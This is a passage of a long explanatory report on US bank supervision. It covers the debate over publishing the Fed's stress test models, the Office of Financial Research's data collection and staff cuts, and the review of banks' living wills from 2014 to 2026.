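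Barr replies that banks already knew a great deal. The Fed published a description of its methods every year, gave more detail from 2019, and phased in material model changes over two years. He compares full disclosure to handing out the questions before an exam. He thinks the test, like a real crisis, should happen under conditions that nobody knows in advance.

Publishing the stress test models is only partly like showing students the exam questions in advance. A student who sees the questions can memorise the answers without learning the subject, but a bank that responds to the test by selling risky loans becomes safer. The danger is that a bank will find ways to improve its result without reducing its risk, which is easier the more mistakes the models contain.

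Those mistakes also support the practical argument for publication. The American Bankers Association and the other plaintiffs point out that anyone can now examine the models and suggest corrections. Morgan Stanley successfully challenged its 2025 buffer before the Fed released the full models, so banks already had some way to correct errors. Publication should still help, because a bank that can run the Fed's equations on its own loans can tell where an unexpected figure comes from.

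PwC reports that the Fed's final documents for the 2026 test have since made one small correction to the published description of a model, but this did not change the path of longer-term interest rates.

The third argument is that requirements should be steadier. A bank plans its lending and dividends years ahead, which is harder when its requirement rises one summer and falls the next. The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly volatility of requirements by about 50% without materially affecting their overall level.

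Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Suppose a bank's projected fall in capital is normally 3% of its risk-weighted assets but jumps to 5% for one year. Leaving dividends aside, its buffer would rise by two points and then fall by two. With two-year averaging, the buffer would be 4% for two years and then return to 3%, moving by only one point each time because each year's result makes up half of the average.

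Averaging treats a real increase in risk the same way. If the bank has made riskier loans and its projected fall stays at 5%, its buffer will be 4% in the first year, one percentage point below what the Fed's latest estimate implies. PwC's *Our Take* (2025) notes that Barr also opposed averaging. The Fed could have adopted averaging while keeping the models private.

### Barr's case against it

In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) makes ten objections. Several concern what banks and the Fed will do once the models are public.

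He expects the models to change too slowly. Banks invent products and take new risks, and the Fed has to adjust its models to keep up. If every material adjustment needs a public review, the Fed will make fewer of them and make them later. He also doubts that its staff can publish models and scenarios, answer the comments and run the test within a single year.

Comments are also likely to be one-sided, since banks have little reason to report errors in their favour. The industry is well organised to comment. Its associations sent the Fed a letter about the 2026 scenarios on December 1, 2025, and a second about the models and the new process in February 2026 (SIFMA and others, 2026).

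This problem arises even if every comment is correct. Suppose a model contains ten errors of $1 billion each. Five overstate losses and five understate them, so the total is right. Banks report only the five that overstate losses, and the Fed fixes them. Each correction makes part of the model more accurate, but the model now underestimates total losses by $5 billion.

Supporters can answer that academics, advocacy groups and rival firms may report the other five. The comment process is open to all of them, and some will try. But without the banks' loan files, they will find it harder to show that a particular assumption is too generous.

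The first round of comments provides weak evidence on this point. PwC lists milder shocks to some commodity prices, including oil, among the changes between the proposed and final scenarios for 2026. But the Fed described the final scenarios as substantially similar to the proposed ones, and one round is too few to establish a pattern.

Barr also expects banks to game the test. They could buy assets whose risks the Fed's models underestimate, or make their balance sheets look safer around the snapshot date. Barr says the Fed conceded in the October proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much. Without that estimate, it is hard to see how the Fed could be confident that overall requirements would stay about the same.

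His last major worry is that banks will copy the Fed's models and neglect their own, which he calls a "model monoculture". Glasserman and Tangirala had noticed the same incentive when the models were still mostly private. If many banks also buy the assets that the models treat leniently, they will suffer simultaneous losses that neither they nor the Fed expected.

### One percentage point of capital

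The October proposal contained new versions of the models and a plan to publish them. Barr thinks many of the changes made the test easier. The new mortgage model, for example, left out regional differences in losses. The new model of operational risk (losses from events such as fraud and lawsuits) no longer responded to economic conditions in the scenario.

He reports that if the Fed had used its new models of credit, market and operational risk in the 2024 or 2025 test, the banks' projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher. That is about $115 billion of capital across the banks.

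For the small bank with $60 of risk-weighted assets, one percentage point is 60 cents of capital. In the earlier example, its ratio fell from 10% to 8% under stress. With the new models it would fall to about 9%, even though its loans are the same.

The $115 billion is an increase in projected capital, and requirements would probably fall by less. If Citigroup's projected fall were 2.2 points instead of 3.2, its buffer would drop from 3.6% to about 2.6%. The buffers of the 12 banks already at the 2.5% minimum would not change.

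The Fed responds that a fourth new model, which projects revenue, would largely offset the effect of the other three. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the proposed model would use the banking industry's estimates of noninterest income and expenses, which would encourage banks to make those estimates more optimistic.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about the revenue model, and the Fed has again asked for comments on part of it. Nobody yet knows how the final combination of models will affect capital requirements. Barr reasonably argues that two years of past tests are a short period for judging the effect, especially since both years were fairly calm for large banks.

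### The published test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Barr's main historical example is the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Congress created these two companies to support home lending. They buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against default, and by mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US mortgage debt. A 1992 law set up a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to base a capital requirement on a stress test.

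OFHEO took almost a decade to write the test, which came into force in 2002. The law required full disclosure, so OFHEO published the scenarios, the equations and every estimated parameter. Economists called the test state of the art. Three of them, including Joseph Stiglitz, concluded that if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

The companies met it in all 24 quarters it was in force, with plenty of capital to spare. On September 6, 2008, the government judged them insolvent and took control of them. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

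Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, investigated why the test had missed the problem. They studied the part of the model that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated that part from loans made between 1979 and 1997, and it never updated the estimates or added new variables, although lending standards changed a great deal in those years.

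Frame and colleagues first ran the model exactly as OFHEO had published it. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted at four to five times the rate it predicted. The researchers then re-estimated the model every quarter with the latest data. They used a large commercial dataset that identified loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had acquired, because the two companies had not released data on individual loans at the time. The updated model predicted a substantial rise in defaults from 2005 onwards. Its forecasts improved further when the researchers added information such as borrowers' credit scores and how well lenders had documented the loans.

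Finally, they used each version to calculate how much capital the companies needed:

| Model and scenario | When the test would have found too little capital |
|---|---|
| OFHEO's original model and scenario | Not before the companies failed |
| Updated model with added variables | About a year earlier than mid-2008 |
| The same model, with the fall in house prices that really followed 2006 | End of 2006 |

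The scenario was a separate problem. OFHEO assumed that house prices would rise for the first two and a half years and eventually fall by 11%, but they fell by 18%. Frame and colleagues do not blame OFHEO much for this, because a scenario severe enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it was worth. The test also ignored future lending, and loans made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage.

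So a better model would have given a useful warning, but probably a late one, because by the middle of 2007 the companies had already taken on some of their worst loans. To get the earlier warning, at the end of 2006, a supervisor would have had to guess correctly how far house prices would fall.

Frame and colleagues give publication as one possible reason OFHEO left its model unchanged, since changing a published model would have meant an awkward administrative process. This supports Barr's argument, but less firmly than he suggests when he cites the episode. OFHEO had no duty to review its model every year, whereas the Fed must now publish its models annually and writes a new scenario each time. The new process gives the Fed a regular chance to change its models, even if it also makes each change slower.

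The case also supports publication. Frame and colleagues could find the fault because OFHEO had published its equations. In principle, someone could have done the same work in 2006. But outsiders lacked the companies' loan data, and the companies, which had both the data and the model, had no incentive to announce that they needed more capital.

### Hedges that lasted as long as the test

Barr's other example comes from the late 2010s, when the Fed had not yet released its full models. Some banks bought what he calls "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the Fed's scenario. The contracts were short-term, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely.

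Suppose a bank pays $1 million for a contract that pays $500 million if share prices halve within three months. The Fed's scenario contains a market crash, so the test counts the $500 million, which reduces the bank's projected losses. In a real recession, share prices might take a year to fall that far. The contract would expire before then, and a replacement would cost far more because a crash would no longer seem unlikely.

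According to Barr, such hedges cut projected losses by billions of dollars at some banks. He does not name the banks or give exact amounts, and he is a committed opponent of publication. Still, the banks' incentive to hedge this way is clear enough, and the hedges cost them little.

The banks gamed the stress tests without the full models. They needed only a good idea of the next scenario, which anyone could get from earlier ones. Keeping the models private is therefore not enough to prevent gaming. Publishing them would probably make gaming more precise, because a bank could calculate how much each hedge or asset would improve its result before buying it.

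Supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges through ordinary supervision. They could decide that a contract offered no real protection even though it satisfied the model. That decision is harder to make if a bank can show that it has complied with a published rule.

The second market shock in the new rules should make the test a little harder to game. A bank that hedges against one shock may still lose heavily in the other, and the Fed counts the worse result. But a bank that knows the models can look for trades that reduce its losses in both.

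### Whether the Fed's model can stay independent

Banks can comment on the Fed's models without controlling them, because the Fed can reject their comments. Well-informed criticism may also improve the Fed's estimates. But the Fed needs a way to find the errors that banks do not report, or it will keep learning only about those that make the models too strict. It could, for instance, compare its projections with actual losses in past downturns or pay researchers to look for places where the models are too lenient.

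Using banks' estimates as inputs is a more direct threat, because the test's results are so sensitive to projected revenue. If banks supply part of the revenue estimate, the Fed relies on them for a number it previously tried to estimate itself. Barr points out that the Fed's policy lists independence among the principles for its models.

### Separating the test from the capital rules

Barr proposes that the Fed stop using the test to set the stress capital buffer, because that use made notice and comment necessary. The Fed would instead set buffers by ordinary regulation, with public comment, and could then keep its models and scenarios private. It could change them quickly and run several very different scenarios each year. It would still publish every bank's results.

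Most large banks outside the globally important group would keep a buffer of 2.5%. Globally important banks with large trading businesses would need more, and Barr suggests a new requirement based on their trading risks. If test results showed that these fixed buffers were routinely too low or too high, the Fed would revise the regulation.

Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, wants something similar. 鲍 reports that Appel considers the stress test increasingly hollow and thinks the Fed should stop using it to set requirements and instead use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

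Barr acknowledges that a standard 2.5% buffer would make requirements fit individual banks less closely. Little would change for the 12 banks already at that minimum. But the US arm of UBS has a buffer of 5.2% and Deutsche Bank's is higher, so their requirements would no longer reflect what the Fed had learned about them.

For such cases, Barr would have the Fed use its existing legal power to order a bank to hold more capital, much as British regulators set extra requirements for individual banks. He would reserve these orders for exceptional circumstances, so officials would have to decide each time that a bad stress test result justified one, and defend the decision to the bank. At present, a bad result raises the bank's capital buffer automatically, so the increase does not depend on officials' willingness to act, which the SEC lacked with Lehman.

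## The Office of Financial Research and the supply of data

The Fed's stress test covers a few dozen banks and starts from data those banks report. It cannot show who else has lent to a bank's largest borrowers, or how much hedge funds owe all the banks combined. In 2010, Congress created the Office of Financial Research (OFR) to collect this kind of information from across the financial system. The office has since made some very large markets visible to regulators, though in one case this took fourteen years. The Treasury is now cutting the office's staff by nearly two-thirds.

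### What Congress built

The OFR is part of the Treasury and works mainly for the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Dodd-Frank Act created both. The Treasury secretary chairs the council, and the heads of the federal financial regulators sit on it, so agencies such as the SEC and the Fed have a place to compare what they know.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), the office can write rules and issue subpoenas only to collect and standardize data. On the council's behalf, it can demand information from large bank holding companies and from other financial firms that the council might place under Fed supervision. The law requires the council to use public information and information its member agencies already have before it asks a firm for anything new.

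If the OFR finds that six banks have lent heavily to the same shaky hedge fund, it can ask for more data and brief the council, but it cannot make the banks lend less or the fund post more collateral. The council has little power to do so either. It can formally recommend a rule to the agency in charge, which it has done once, for money market funds in 2012. It can also vote to designate a firm that is not a bank for Fed supervision. It designated three insurers and General Electric's lending arm, but all four had lost that designation by 2018, and the Fed never finished the rules it would have applied to them.

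The OFR can therefore help supervisors understand a bank, but any limit has to come from another agency.

Bank holding companies with more than $250 billion of assets pay for the office through fees, so Congress does not vote on its budget each year. Congress also gave the director a six-year term to provide some continuity between administrations. But the president can dismiss the director at any time, no director has served a full term, and the office has had no permanent director since 2022.

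### A code for each firm

To find out how much a firm owes, a regulator has to recognise that firm in other firms' records. Suppose three banks have lent $2 billion, $3 billion and $4 billion to one fund. The first bank lists the fund as Smith Capital, the second as Smith Cap. LP, and the third by an account number. A regulator who reads all three banks' records may see three medium-sized borrowers instead of one that owes $9 billion.

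The legal entity identifier is a unique code for each company or fund that takes part in financial contracts. If three banks lend to the same fund and all use its code, a computer can add up the loans. A group like Lehman, with its 209 subsidiaries, would need a separate code for each subsidiary and a record of which parent owned it.

In fiscal year 2025, the Office of Financial Research (OFR) began to chair the committee through which more than 80 government authorities oversee the system. The OFR's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* states that nearly 3.1 million codes had been issued by the end of that fiscal year in September 2025, up from under 2 million in 2021.

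A code identifies a borrower but does not show how much it owes, and it is useful only where firms have to include it in their reports. The OFR counts how often regulators write such financial data standards into their rules. It counted seven instances in fiscal 2024 and none in fiscal 2025, which the office attributes to the administration's policy of deregulation.

### Hedge funds and repo

Hedge funds matter to bank supervisors because most hedge funds borrow from securities dealers and bank affiliates. Larger funds, generally those with more than $500 million in assets, report to the SEC every quarter. The OFR combines these reports in its public Hedge Fund Monitor.

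According to the Office of Financial Research's *2025 Annual Report to Congress*, these funds held about $11.8 trillion of assets in June 2025, or $2.60 for every dollar of their investors' money. Funds that bet on economic trends, or on small price differences between similar securities, averaged more than $6. At that level, a fund's investors would lose everything if its assets fell in value by about one-sixth. The funds' borrowing through repo (short-term loans secured by securities) had risen by 154% in two and a half years to $3.1 trillion.

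The monitor can show supervisors when the whole industry is borrowing more, which they could not learn from examining one bank's records. But its figures are quarterly, so they are not much help in a panic that lasts a week.

The OFR collects daily data on repo. Trouble spread partly through repo in 2008, when Lehman lost most of the money it had borrowed in that market. The office divides the market into four parts, according to whether a clearing house guarantees the trades and whether a third party handles the cash and collateral. Brookings notes that the office began to collect data on centrally cleared repo in 2019. Until December 2024, regulators had no regular record of individual trades in the part of the market where two firms trade without a clearing house or a third party.

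This turned out to be the largest part of the market. The OFR found more than $5 trillion of loans there, over twice what it had expected. Regulators could already see another $7 trillion, so more than two-fifths of the market had been missing from their trade data.

Brokers and dealers with at least $10 billion of these loans outstanding had to start reporting first, and other financial companies above the threshold followed in July 2025. Banks and dealers are on one side of most trades, but collecting data only from them would miss about $1.5 trillion of the loans that funds and similar firms report. The partners in those loans, some of them abroad, do not report to the OFR.

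### The Treasury market in April 2025

Investors usually buy US government bonds when they are frightened, which pushes the bonds' interest rates down. But in the second week of April 2025, when share prices fell sharply, the rate on ten-year bonds rose by almost half a percentage point. Many people suspected that hedge funds were abandoning a popular strategy called the basis trade, as they had in March 2020. The new data soon helped to show whether this was happening, which regulators could not have determined in 2008.

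In a basis trade, a fund simultaneously buys a government bond and sells a futures contract, which commits it to deliver the bond later at a fixed price. Suppose the bond costs $100 and the fund ends up with $100.20 three months later, after all interest. Because that 20-cent profit is so small, the fund borrows $98 of the price through repo and puts up only $2 of its own money, on which it earns 10%.

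If markets become volatile, the lender may want the fund to put up $4 instead of $2. A fund that does not have the extra money must sell the bond and repay the loan. When many funds do this at once, bond prices fall and interest rates rise.

If funds had been abandoning the trade, their repo borrowing against government bonds should have dropped, especially against the bonds traders usually deliver under futures contracts. The daily data showed that hedge funds had borrowed at least $1.4 trillion against government bonds, with no large decline in April or May. Borrowing against the ten-year bonds most suitable for delivery had gone up. The OFR concluded that funds had not abandoned the trade on any large scale.

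The OFR also considered two other explanations for the rise in rates. Foreign investors had sold too few bonds to move the market much. Some hedge funds had left a similar trade, which combines bonds with interest rate swaps, but repo borrowing against the relevant bonds had not fallen much. The OFR could not say what had caused the rise, and it still cannot measure the basis trade precisely.

Ruling out hedge funds, the main suspect, was still useful because officials who wrongly blamed them might have rushed to restrict them or to rescue their lenders. In *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system*, Feldberg recalls that OFR researchers warned about the basis trade well before March 2020 and later concluded that it had not been the biggest cause of that month's trouble. Feldberg used to work at the OFR, so the account is friendly to the agency.

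A supervisor could not learn from any of this whether a bank's property loans are worth what the bank claims. The repo data cover one kind of lending, though a very large one, and they show exposures more clearly than likely losses.

### Whether banks can add up their own exposures

In the repo collection, firms report individual trades and the OFR adds them up. For many other exposures, a supervisor has to ask the bank for the total, which the bank may struggle to produce.

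Suppose a property company has a loan from a bank's London office, a derivative with the bank's New York trading desk and a credit line from its Singapore subsidiary. The three offices use different computer systems, two of which came from other banks that the bank bought years ago. Staff combine the figures by hand once a month to get the bank's total exposure to the company. If the company gets into trouble mid-month, the latest total is out of date, and a new one may take days.

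The Basel Committee's principles on risk data, known as BCBS 239, are meant to prevent this. In the latest count, from 2023, two of 31 banks fully complied. The committee thought all 31 had more work to do, if only to stay compliant, according to Finextra's *Banks still lagging in meeting risk data aggregation and reporting principles*.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has not been satisfied with their progress either. In a letter quoted by A-Team Insight, it complained of "significant gaps" and of banks that could not give a credible date for finishing the work. The ECB's 2025 review still found structural weaknesses in this area, according to the consultancy iason's summary.

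The reports that banks send to their supervisors also contain errors. The ECB runs automatic checks on them, for example to see whether related figures agree. The ECB's *Aggregated Data Quality Tables* (2026) show that about 46% of banks failed at least one check in one recent quarter, and nearly 50% in another. Supervisors therefore regularly have to ask banks for corrections. One failed check may be trivial, however, so these figures do not mean that half the banks have unreliable accounts.

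The legal entity identifier should make this addition easier, because all three offices in the example could use the same code for the property company. But the bank still has to put the code into its old systems and connect them, which is expensive and brings in no direct revenue. Banks in the United States also lost one reason to do this work when the Fed ended its qualitative objection.

### The cuts

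The OFR originally planned for 231 staff in fiscal 2025 and then lowered the figure to 196. In its budget for 2026, the Office of Financial Research planned to shrink to 72, made up of 70 employees of its own and two Treasury lawyers. The budget for 2027 keeps that number:

| Fiscal year | 2025 (actual) | 2026 (estimate) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $100.5 million | $85.5 million | $62.0 million |
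| Data staff | 29 | 10 | 10 |
| Technology staff | 68 | 22 | 22 |
| Research staff | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Management and support staff | 52 | 16 | 16 |
| **Total staff** | **189** | **72** | **72** |

Nearly all of the drop in spending in 2027 comes from the end of one-time costs such as severance pay, rather than from a second round of cuts. Without those costs, the office would spend about $62 million in both 2026 and 2027, roughly half of the $119 million it spent in 2024.

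Staff figures for 2025 differ between documents because they measure different things. The 189 in the table is in full-time equivalents, which count hours worked over the whole year. The annual report gives headcounts of 188 at the start of the fiscal year, 205 in January 2025 and 109 at the end of September. An average of 189 seems high for a year that ended with 109 employees, perhaps because it includes people who had agreed to resign but were still on paid leave.

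By March 2026, the office had about 100 employees, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis*. The office had told them that layoffs would reduce its staff to 70. CFO Brew's *Treasury plans to shrink office that analyzes financial system risks* (2026) gives May 15 as the deadline. If the layoffs went ahead as planned, the office now has about 70 employees.

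The office has shrunk before. *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* (Kutler, 2026) reports that it went from 210 staff to 152 in fiscal 2018 and then lost another 40 positions. It grew again under President Biden. These swings are awkward for an office whose main projects take years, since a new data collection needs a rule, a system to receive the reports, and people who can recognize errors in them.

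The latest cuts have already ended the Joint Analysis Data Environment, a shared computer platform that the OFR launched in 2023 so that staff from all the council's agencies could analyse the same data. Such a platform would have made it easier for the SEC or the New York Fed to come across what the other knew about Lehman, though it would not have forced them to share information.

### Duplication, burden and private credit

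Republicans in Congress have tried several times to abolish the OFR, most recently in 2025, when the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision could not go into that year's budget bill. Their main argument, that the office duplicates other agencies' work, is partly true. The Fed publishes its own financial stability report twice a year, the SEC has had a division of economists and risk analysts since 2009, and the first half of the OFR's annual report covers much of the same material as the council's.

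The argument is weaker for data collection, because no other agency had collected data on the missing repo trades, and the other regulators now use that data. The argument also depends on those regulators having spare staff, and the Fed is cutting its supervisory staff too.

Critics also object to the burden on firms. Large banks pay fees that Congress does not control, and firms covered by the repo rule must report every day. Some critics have accused the office of exceeding its authority and exposing confidential data to hackers, although Kutler notes that it has never had a data breach. The cuts lower the fees, which the OFR expects to fall from $94 million in 2025 to $52 million in 2027. They do not repeal the repo rule, so firms must still report their trades, but the office will have fewer people to study them. The office says it is using AI to automate some of its data processing,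 which may make up for part of the loss.

In June 2025, more than 50 former officials and academics, including former Fed chairs Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, wrote to Congress to defend the office. Feldberg, who helped write the letter, thinks the cuts are especially badly timed because of the growth of private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to businesses, as banks do. He puts the market's size at $2 trillion and its growth at 20% a year. He points out that the OFR, the council and the Fed had all recently admitted that they lacked the data to understand it fully.

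The OFR's 2025 report describes the risk from private credit to the financial system as low because private credit funds borrow much less than banks do, relative to their size, and their investors mostly cannot withdraw money quickly. Both are good reasons. A fund with little debt can lose a lot before its lenders lose anything.

The risk to a bank also depends on how its loans connect. Suppose a bank lends to a private credit fund, which lends to a software company that also borrows from the bank directly. If the company fails, the bank loses money on its own loan and the fund becomes a riskier borrower. The bank may not know what the fund holds, in which case a supervisor who looks only at the bank's records will not know either. The OFR's previous annual report had listed activity outside the banks among its data gaps, along with uninsured bank deposits, according to ABA Banking Journal's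 *Federal report identifies CRE, cybersecurity as financial stability risks* (2024).

The gap remained in November 2026, when the Fed tried to measure borrowing for AI data centres and other advanced computing. Its financial stability report, summarised in 第一财经's *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026), found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of such debt by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. At least $1.1 trillion was outstanding in public markets. The Fed could not give a precise total, partly because of large private credit deals. Technology companies had also signed future leases and guaranteed other firms' debts, so they could lose far more in a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

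The OFR could probably use its existing powers to make private lenders report their loans, much as it did with repo. It would have to write the rule, build the collection and check the data with a data staff of ten.

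## Living wills

Data on trades and loans can show supervisors what a bank owns and owes, but not what would happen if it failed. The Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest banks to cover this in living wills, also called resolution plans. The Fed reviews them with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks.

In 2014, the FDIC rejected all 11 living wills it reviewed. In May 2026, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve found no shortcomings in the plans of the eight largest US banks or of 56 foreign ones. The banks had improved their plans by then, but the review had also become lighter. When Credit Suisse was about to fail in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for it but chose not to use it.

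### What a plan must contain

The eight largest US banks submit a living will every two years, alternating between a full plan and a "targeted" one that covers only some of the topics. Each plan has a confidential part and a public summary.

A bank starts by identifying its critical operations, core business lines and material entities. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Resolution Plans* (2019) defines critical operations as those whose failure would threaten US financial stability, and core business lines as those whose failure would cost the bank a lot of revenue, profit or value. Material entities are the subsidiaries and foreign offices that are significant to a critical operation or core business line, or to winding up the bank.

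The bank then has to match its operations and business lines to its legal entities. Managers usually think of a business such as payments as one unit, but bankruptcy law applies to each company separately. Suppose the payments business holds customers' money in a New York bank, employs its staff through a London company and uses software that a third subsidiary licenses. If that subsidiary goes bankrupt, payments may stop even though the New York bank is sound.

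The Code of Federal Regulations' *Informational content of a full resolution plan* lists what else a plan must contain. The bank must estimate how much capital and cash each material entity would need in a failure, and where that money would come from. It must explain how it identifies to whom it has pledged collateral, who holds it and in which country. Lehman's supervisors lacked this information about its liquidity pool. The bank must also describe where it records its derivatives, name its major trading partners, and analyse whether the failure of any one of them could cause its own failure.

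Finally, the plan sets out the steps of the bankruptcy, how long each would take, and what could go wrong. The bank has to list the computer systems it would rely on and disclose any gaps in them.

### How the bankruptcy would work

Bank of America's *2025 Public Executive Summary* (2025) sets out a "single point of entry" strategy. Under this strategy, only the parent company would go bankrupt, and its subsidiaries would stay open long enough to be sold or wound down.

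Suppose a parent company owns a bank and a securities dealer. The parent has also borrowed $8 from long-term bondholders and invested it in government bonds. The dealer has $4 of capital and loses $5, so it is insolvent by $1. The parent gives it $5 of the government bonds, which restores its capital to $4. The parent then files for bankruptcy. Its shareholders and bondholders bear the losses, while the bank's depositors can still withdraw their money and the dealer can still pay its trading partners.

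The plan works only if the parent sends enough money in time. If the dealer needs $9, the parent's $8 cannot save it. If the parent waits too long to file for bankruptcy, it may already have spent the $8 trying to survive. Regulators therefore expect banks to estimate what each subsidiary would need during the bankruptcy and to set triggers for when directors should act.

Derivatives make these estimates difficult. Many contracts let the other party cancel if the dealer or its parent goes bankrupt, and a rush of cancellations could destroy the dealer. By 2016, all eight banks had signed an industry agreement that requires the other party to wait briefly before cancelling. This gives the dealer time to transfer contracts to other firms and close the rest gradually, but the cost of doing so depends on market conditions that nobody can know in advance.

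### Why the bank writes it

The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* explains that the process works largely by making banks think continually about their own failure. For example, a bank that has to report which subsidiary employs its payments staff must first find out, and it may then discover that the arrangement makes no sense and change it.

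Living wills also make it easier for supervisors to ask a bank about its possible failure. New York Fed officials feared that asking Lehman for this information would suggest it was in trouble. Every large bank now has to provide it on a fixed schedule, so a request no longer suggests that a particular bank is in trouble.

A living will is a bank's own description of itself, and the bank has good reason to make its failure look manageable. A supervisor who only reads the plan may learn what the bank believes or wants the supervisor to believe, but has to test the plan to learn more.

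### What regulators can do about a bad plan

The agencies classify weaknesses in a plan as shortcomings or deficiencies. A shortcoming raises questions about whether the plan is feasible, and the bank must fix it by its next plan. A deficiency could undermine the plan, and it has legal consequences if both agencies agree on it.

The bank must then submit a revised plan. If that is also inadequate, the agencies can require more capital or cash, or restrict the bank's growth and activities. If the bank still has not fixed the problem two years after the agencies impose such measures, they can order it to sell parts of its business, in consultation with the Financial Stability Oversight Council. If only one agency finds a deficiency, the finding counts as a shortcoming, which carries no penalty (Fortune, 2024).

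The agencies have used these powers against Wells Fargo. In December 2016, they found that the bank had fixed only one of the three deficiencies in its plan. The other two concerned its legal structure and the services its subsidiaries shared. According to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016), the agencies barred the bank from setting up international bank entities or buying any nonbank subsidiary until it fixed both. They also threatened to cap the size of its nonbank and brokerage business if its revised plan, due in March 2017, was inadequate.

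This penalty stopped Wells Fargo from becoming more complicated while its plan was poor. It also gave the bank an incentive to describe itself properly, much as the block on dividends did in the Fed's old qualitative review.

### The grades from 2014 to 2026

The table shows how the results changed in five of the reviews:

| Date of findings | Banks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | 11 US and foreign | The FDIC rejected all 11 plans, but the Fed did not join it |
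| April 2016 | 8 largest US | Both agencies rejected five plans, and one agency alone rejected each of two more |
| November 2022 | 8 largest US | Shortcoming at Citigroup |
| June 2024 | 8 largest US | Shortcomings at four banks, including one that the FDIC considered a deficiency |
| May 2026 | 8 largest US and 56 foreign | No shortcomings |

The plans that the FDIC rejected in 2014 had two common faults, according to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers* (2014). Banks made unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about how customers, trading partners, investors, clearing houses and regulators would behave. They also failed to make, or even identify, the structural changes that would make bankruptcy easier.

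The 2016 findings were more specific. JPMorgan and Bank of America had inadequate models of how much cash their subsidiaries would need. JPMorgan also planned to shrink its derivatives business in a crisis, but it could not show that the plan would work and had no alternative. Bank of New York Mellon had not done enough to identify the services its subsidiaries shared.

Jonathan Gould, who heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and sits on the FDIC's board, thinks the agencies handled these early reviews badly. In *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), he complains that the banks waited until August 2014 for feedback on their 2013 plans, and that the agencies then judged the next plans against expectations they had never made public. The delay was long, but in the August 2014 feedback the agencies publicly told banks to simplify their legal structures, keep shared services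 running and produce reliable information quickly. Several of the 2016 deficiencies were in those areas, so the banks knew roughly what the agencies wanted, even if they did not know how much would be enough.

### Testing Citigroup's derivatives plan

By the 2024 review, the agencies were also testing whether banks could do what their plans described. The Federal Reserve and FDIC (2024) say in a letter to Citigroup that they asked the bank to simulate closing down its derivatives business in a scenario different from the one in its plan. Citigroup had to do this once quickly, and then again after checking the information through its normal procedures.

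Citigroup's systems could not handle the new scenario and assumptions. Its unreliable data also contributed to materially inaccurate estimates of the capital and cash it would need. In the earlier example, the parent would miscalculate the $5 it has to give the dealer. In other tests, Citigroup showed that it could manage collateral under changed conditions and adapt its daily cash forecasts for use in a bankruptcy.

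The other three banks had narrower problems. Bloomberg (2024) reported that JPMorgan could not update some of the economic conditions in its calculations and that Bank of America's plan would not work for some derivatives. Goldman Sachs had not fully captured how complex its derivatives were.

Supervisors could not have found Citigroup's problem just by reading its plan, because the calculations might have looked reasonable in the one scenario the bank had chosen. Through the test, they learned before any crisis that Citigroup could not reliably work out what its own failure would cost. This is some of the best evidence that living wills have helped supervisors understand banks.

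The FDIC considered Citigroup's data problems a deficiency, but the Fed considered them a shortcoming, so they counted as a shortcoming. Travis Hill, then the FDIC's vice chairman, sided with the Fed. In *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill* (2024), he argued that the problems were already the subject of several enforcement actions and that the bank was working on them. That is a fair reason to avoid a second penalty, but the agencies had also found a shortcoming in Citigroup's data management in the previous review, and it was still outstanding.

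### What changed inside the banks

By 2016, besides the agreement on derivatives, many banks had rewritten contracts with important suppliers so that the suppliers would keep working during a bankruptcy as long as the bank paid them. Many had also arranged for subsidiaries to keep sharing services, and banks had gotten better at tracking how much cash each subsidiary needed. Many parent companies had issued a lot of long-term debt, which can absorb losses.

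That debt limits supervisors' understanding of the bank. Better tracking of cash could improve it, at least if the bank can produce the figures quickly when a supervisor asks.

It is harder to tell how much simpler the banks' legal structures have become. In 2016, the agencies reported that many banks had "developed proposals" to simplify them. In 2024, they credited Citigroup with a process for ensuring that each legal entity had a good reason to exist. Neither finding includes the number of subsidiaries a bank closed, and a bank with sensible criteria can still have more subsidiaries than the 209 Lehman had.

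Gould criticises the whole living-will process but agrees that it changed banks' structures. He objects that regulators made these changes through guidance, which is not supposed to be binding, and that planning for failure can make a bank less efficient at serving its customers. Before he joined the OCC, banks hired him to check the models they use to estimate capital and cash needs in bankruptcy. He found that these models depend heavily on assumptions and lack the rigour of other financial models. This criticism is serious because a bank may rely on the models to decide when to file for bankruptcy.

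### The clean result of May 2026

On May 22, 2026, the Federal Reserve and FDIC reported no shortcomings or deficiencies in any of the 64 plans they had reviewed, and said that the four banks with derivatives problems in 2024 had fixed them (*Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters*, 2026). According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, at least some of the eight largest US banks had a shortcoming in every earlier round.

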